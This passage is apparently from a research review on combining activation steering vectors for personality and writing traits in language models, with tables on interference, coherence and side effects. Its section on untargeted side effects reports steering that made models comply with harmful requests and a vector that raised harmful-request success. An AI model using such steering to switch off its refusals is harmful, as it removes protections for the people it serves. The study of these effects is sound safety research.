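The cosines fit this explanation better than the idea that opposed vectors cancel each other. If they cancelled, destructive pairs would have the lowest cosines, but they had the highest. Constructive pairs had a cosine of 0.13 and dominant pairs −0.02. The destructive pairs also included "angry" with "evil" and "evil" with "sarcastic", which hardly conflict in meaning. However, size can't be the whole explanation, because the same calculation gives constructive sums a length of 1.50, only slightly less than the 1.57 for destructive sums.

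Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test random vectors of matching length. Combining the angry vector with a random one would show how much anger is lost simply because the total push is larger. Repeating the 171 pairs at half strength would show how many destructive outcomes remain when the total push is within the range that works for single vectors.

### Four ways to add writing styles

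The same problem of size arises in the experiments of Subbiah and colleagues, who combined up to four vectors, mostly for writing styles. Many of the vectors were already near their limit, because the researchers had tuned each one for the strongest expression that kept coherence at 75 or above out of 100. They compared four methods:

- **Orthogonalised:** remove from the second vector the part that lies along the first, then add both at their tuned strengths.
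- **Different layers:** add each vector at the layer where it works best.
- **Tuned mean:** multiply each vector by its tuned strength and take the average.
- **Unit norm:** rescale all the vectors to the same length, take the average and multiply it by one shared strength.

The table shows the results of steering for two traits at once, on the same kind of short question used to produce the vectors. The change in expression is relative to steering for each trait alone.

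| Method | Qwen: change in expression | Qwen: coherence | Llama: change in expression | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost at least 15 points of expression, and only the unit-norm methods kept the text coherent. The first three methods are harder to compare than they appear in the table, because some of the combinations in their rows are identical. When two traits had different best layers, Subbiah and colleagues used the different-layers method in place of both orthogonalisation and the tuned mean.

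Trait expression fell further as more vectors were added. When Subbiah and colleagues combined four traits in emails and summaries, the traits appeared weakly or not at all with most methods. Interference between the vectors is only one possible reason, since many of them had already lost much of their effect in these tasks when used alone.

For the unit-norm method, part of the decline follows from the formula. The shared strength was about twice the average length of a steering vector, and averaging $n$ vectors divides it by $n$. With two traits, the method added each vector at about its usual length, but with four traits at only half of it. If the vectors are perpendicular, the combined vector also shrinks, from about 1.4 times the usual length with two traits to about the usual length with four. This explains why the text became *more* coherent as the researchers added traits. They suggest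 raising the strength for larger combinations, which would mean retuning it for each number of traits.

### What orthogonalisation corrects

*ORBIT* (2026) describes three ways that simply adding trait vectors can go wrong. A longer vector can dominate a shorter one. Opposed vectors, such as those for concise and expert writing (cosine −0.45), can cancel. Similar vectors, such as those for casual and empathetic writing (cosine 0.46), can push too far in the direction they share.

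If two vectors have length 1 and a cosine of $c$, their sum moves the activation $1+c$ units along each of them. The concise and expert vectors together move it only 0.55 units along each, while the casual and empathetic vectors move it 1.46 units. Orthogonalisation replaces the second vector with

$$v_2^{\perp} = v_2 - (v_2\cdot v_1)\,v_1,$$

which is perpendicular to the first. The sum then moves the activation exactly 1 unit along $v_1$, so the first trait gets its intended dose. Along the original second direction, however, the movement is

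$$v_2\cdot(v_1+v_2^{\perp}) = c + 1 - c^2.$$

Orthogonalisation improves this figure from 1.46 to 1.25 for the casual and empathetic pair, but worsens it from 0.55 to 0.35 for the concise and expert pair. The method favours whichever trait comes first, because it removes the second vector's push against the first trait but leaves the first vector's push against the second.

Dividing both vectors by $1+c$ treats the two traits more equally, because it moves the activation 1 unit along each vector. For the concise and expert pair, this means multiplying both vectors by 1.8, which makes the total push larger and the text more likely to break down. Leaving opposed vectors uncorrected avoids the larger push but weakens both traits.

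*ORBIT* proposes rotating the activation instead of adding vectors to it. Rotation changes an activation's direction but preserves its length, so the activation cannot keep growing as a developer adds traits. Rotation can still turn the activation too far, or towards one trait and away from another.

All these corrections address only the angles between vectors at one layer, and later layers can still make perpendicular vectors interact. Orthogonalisation is also appropriate only if the shared part is unwanted. If honesty and kindness vectors overlap because both traits involve taking the listener seriously, removing the overlap would weaken a quality the developer wants in both.

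### Different layers and sequential training

Steering at different layers lets a developer add each vector where it works best and avoids adding them all to the same activation. The vectors still combine, because the residual stream carries the first one forward to the layer where the second is added. This may be why the method did no better than the others for writing styles.

*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports more success, finding that adding vectors works reliably when each attribute has a suitable layer and strength. One of its combinations is output language with conciseness, which are nearly independent because a person can be brief or long-winded in any language. They may be easier to combine than honesty and kindness, which often affect the same sentence.

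*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct a problem that arises when vectors are applied at different layers. Researchers normally make every vector from unsteered activations, but the first vector changes the activations that reach later layers, so the second vector may no longer suit them. The paper's method, sequential adaptive steering, makes the first vector as usual, by training a linear classifier to separate high and low examples of a trait. It trains the classifier for the second trait on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations that the first vector has shifted by random amounts. The third classifier learns from activations shifted by the first two vectors, and so on.

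The random amounts matter because a constant shift at the same layer would leave the direction between high and low examples unchanged. A random shift adds variation unrelated to the second trait, so the classifier learns to ignore the direction of that variation. The result resembles orthogonalisation, except that the second vector is kept away from the first vector's later effects as well as the first vector itself. The cosines between the trait vectors did shrink, as this account predicts.

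Hoppe and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B with a target personality of high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. A judge scored, from 1 to 5, the answers to a questionnaire. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model and tends to rise when the text becomes disjointed.

| Method | Extraversion (target: high) | Neuroticism (target: high) | Agreeableness (target: low) | Perplexity |
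|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Separately trained vectors | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Sequential adaptive steering | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Sequential, at random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

Sequential training moved all three traits much further and did less damage. It needs well-chosen layers, since at random ones the scores stayed close to those of the unsteered model (last row). Perplexity still rose by 46 per cent, and the questionnaire asks for answers of fewer than 15 words, which are too short to show much incoherence. Hoppe and colleagues add that the safe strength for each trait falls as the number of traits rises. Their method can reduce interference between traits, but the total steering strength is still limited.

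A similar limit appears when researchers change a model's weights instead of its activations. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) trained a separate copy of a model on each trait and subtracted the original weights to get a vector of weight changes. When they added one vector, its strength had a correlation above 0.9 with the model's questionnaire score for that trait. When they added five at once, the average correlation was 0.58 to 0.65, depending on the merging method, compared with 0.83 for prompting. The drop may overstate how much the vectors interfere with each other, because the strengths of the five vectors ranged only up to 0.4, compared with 2.0 for a single vector, and a narrower range lowers a correlation. They kept the strengths low because the model followed instructions less well once the total exceeded 2.0.

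### Side effects on untargeted traits

Even one vector can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured this for five steering methods in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They tried to reduce hallucination, reduce bias or stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and then tested the steered models on 18 datasets. They summarised the changes in everything that they had not targeted as

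$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}}-y_d\big)^2},$$

where $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ before steering.

Reasoning was hardly affected, with entanglement below 2 per cent in every case, so a developer who checked only reasoning scores would miss nearly all the side effects. Social behaviours such as sycophancy, and normative ones such as moral judgement and political opinion, changed most. On average these changes exceeded 10 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and were about 5 per cent in the other two models, but the worst cases were much larger. Steering against hallucination moved political answers up to 28 per cent to the left or 25 per cent to the right, depending on the model.

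The largest harms to social behaviour, up to 76 per cent, need careful reading because the most effective interventions in the study made models comply with harmful requests. Siu and colleagues warn against judging helpful steering by these results. Several of the methods also delete a direction from the activations instead of adding one.

Side effects depended on the method as well as the target. Two methods for reducing one kind of hallucination in Llama had opposite effects on another kind. Removing a filter that rejected settings with large effects on ordinary prompts often more than doubled entanglement.

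Conditional steering acts only when a prompt's activations resemble those of a chosen type of prompt. In tests on refusal, it was as effective as unfiltered steering and had much smaller side effects. It worked badly for bias because prompts about bias resembled ordinary ones too closely, so the steering switched on when it should not have. Selective steering for honesty also depends on recognising the cases where it should apply.

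Siu and colleagues steered towards one target at a time, so they did not test whether the effects of combined vectors add up. Predicting a combined effect requires the separate signed effects, which they also report for each dataset. The entanglement score is not enough because it squares every change and so loses its sign. For example, if five vectors each change sycophancy by 5 points and the effects add up, the total is 25 points when all the changes are increases, but only 5 when three are increases and two are decreases.

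A safety test of this kind could build on Feng and colleagues' results. The inventive vector raised the success rate of harmful requests from 25.3 to 29.8 per cent, and the nervous vector lowered it to 21.1 per cent. If the effects are additive, a model with both vectors should comply with 25.6 per cent of harmful requests, almost the same rate as the unsteered model.

### Being honest without being cruel

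Additivity concerns average scores, and good averages on two values do not show that a model can reconcile them. Suppose a model gives feedback on ten weak manuscripts. Five replies are honest but cruel, and the other five are kind but evasive. Half the replies are honest and half are kind, but none is both. Another model could have the same averages if five of its replies were both honest and kind and five were neither. A researcher has to score honesty and kindness together in each reply to tell the two models apart.

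Even a reply that shows both kindness and honesty may not combine them well. "You're so talented! This manuscript is worthless" contains a kind sentence and a possibly honest one. We want the reply to tell the truth kindly, which requires a relation between the two values and not just the presence of both. The right balance also depends on the situation. A surgeon must make sure that a patient understands a serious risk, while a dinner guest has no duty to volunteer an opinion of the soup. A fixed sum of vectors adds the same amount of each trait in both cases, so later layers would have to determine how the traits should combine.

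Feng and colleagues give a case study of conflicting traits in which a public defender with urgent court deadlines is invited to a team lunch. Without steering, the model writes a warm refusal that mentions being swamped. With steering, it writes, "Thanks, but I'll pass this time", and mentions the next day's hearings. Feng and colleagues say that combining the vectors resolves the conflict. But the balance between the traits was set by a separate prompt, which asks the model before each reply how much of each trait the situation calls for. The vectors then applied the model's answer, which here was to add the dependable vector at strength 1, subtract the outgoing vector at strength 1 and subtract the compassionate vector at strength 0.5. This combination also made the reply *less* compassionate, whereas being honest without being cruel requires keeping both honesty and compassion.

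In a larger test with 800 turns of dialogue, a judge preferred this system's replies to the unsteered model's 73 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the model. These figures are hard to trust because the judge's prompt labels which reply is steered. A fairer comparison would hide the labels and give the unsteered model the same chosen adjustments as written instructions.

Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of a conflict between honesty and kindness. It found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *The Geometry of Yes*, steering towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" was linked to sycophancy, and suppressing such positive emotions made the model less sycophantic but harsher. Warmth and agreement seem to increase and decrease together along these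 directions.

If effects are additive, a second vector could offset an unwanted effect of the first. Suppose the first vector lowers both sycophancy and warmth by 10 points, and the second raises warmth by 10 and sycophancy by 4. Together they would lower sycophancy by 6 points and leave warmth unchanged. But these would be average changes, and the extra warmth might appear mainly in replies to good manuscripts, where honesty and kindness didn't conflict in the first place.

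*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tests a different relation, whether a less sycophantic model still agrees with true claims. Vectors for roles such as "skeptic" and "judge" reduced sycophancy by 68 to 98 per cent as much as a vector built for that purpose. With these role vectors, a Qwen model still judged all 16 true and false claims correctly. This is encouraging because a vector that only made the model disagree should have caused errors on the true claims. With only 16 claims, however, a model with an error rate as high as 17 per cent would still get a perfect score about one time in 20, and the test measures accuracy rather than tact.

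None of these studies adds an honesty vector to a kindness vector and checks how the model replies when the truth is unwelcome. A researcher could test this by asking the model for feedback on strong and weak manuscripts, steering with each vector alone and with both, and recording the verdict and tone of every reply. If the model handles the relation between honesty and kindness, adding the kindness vector should soften the wording of a negative verdict but leave the verdict negative.
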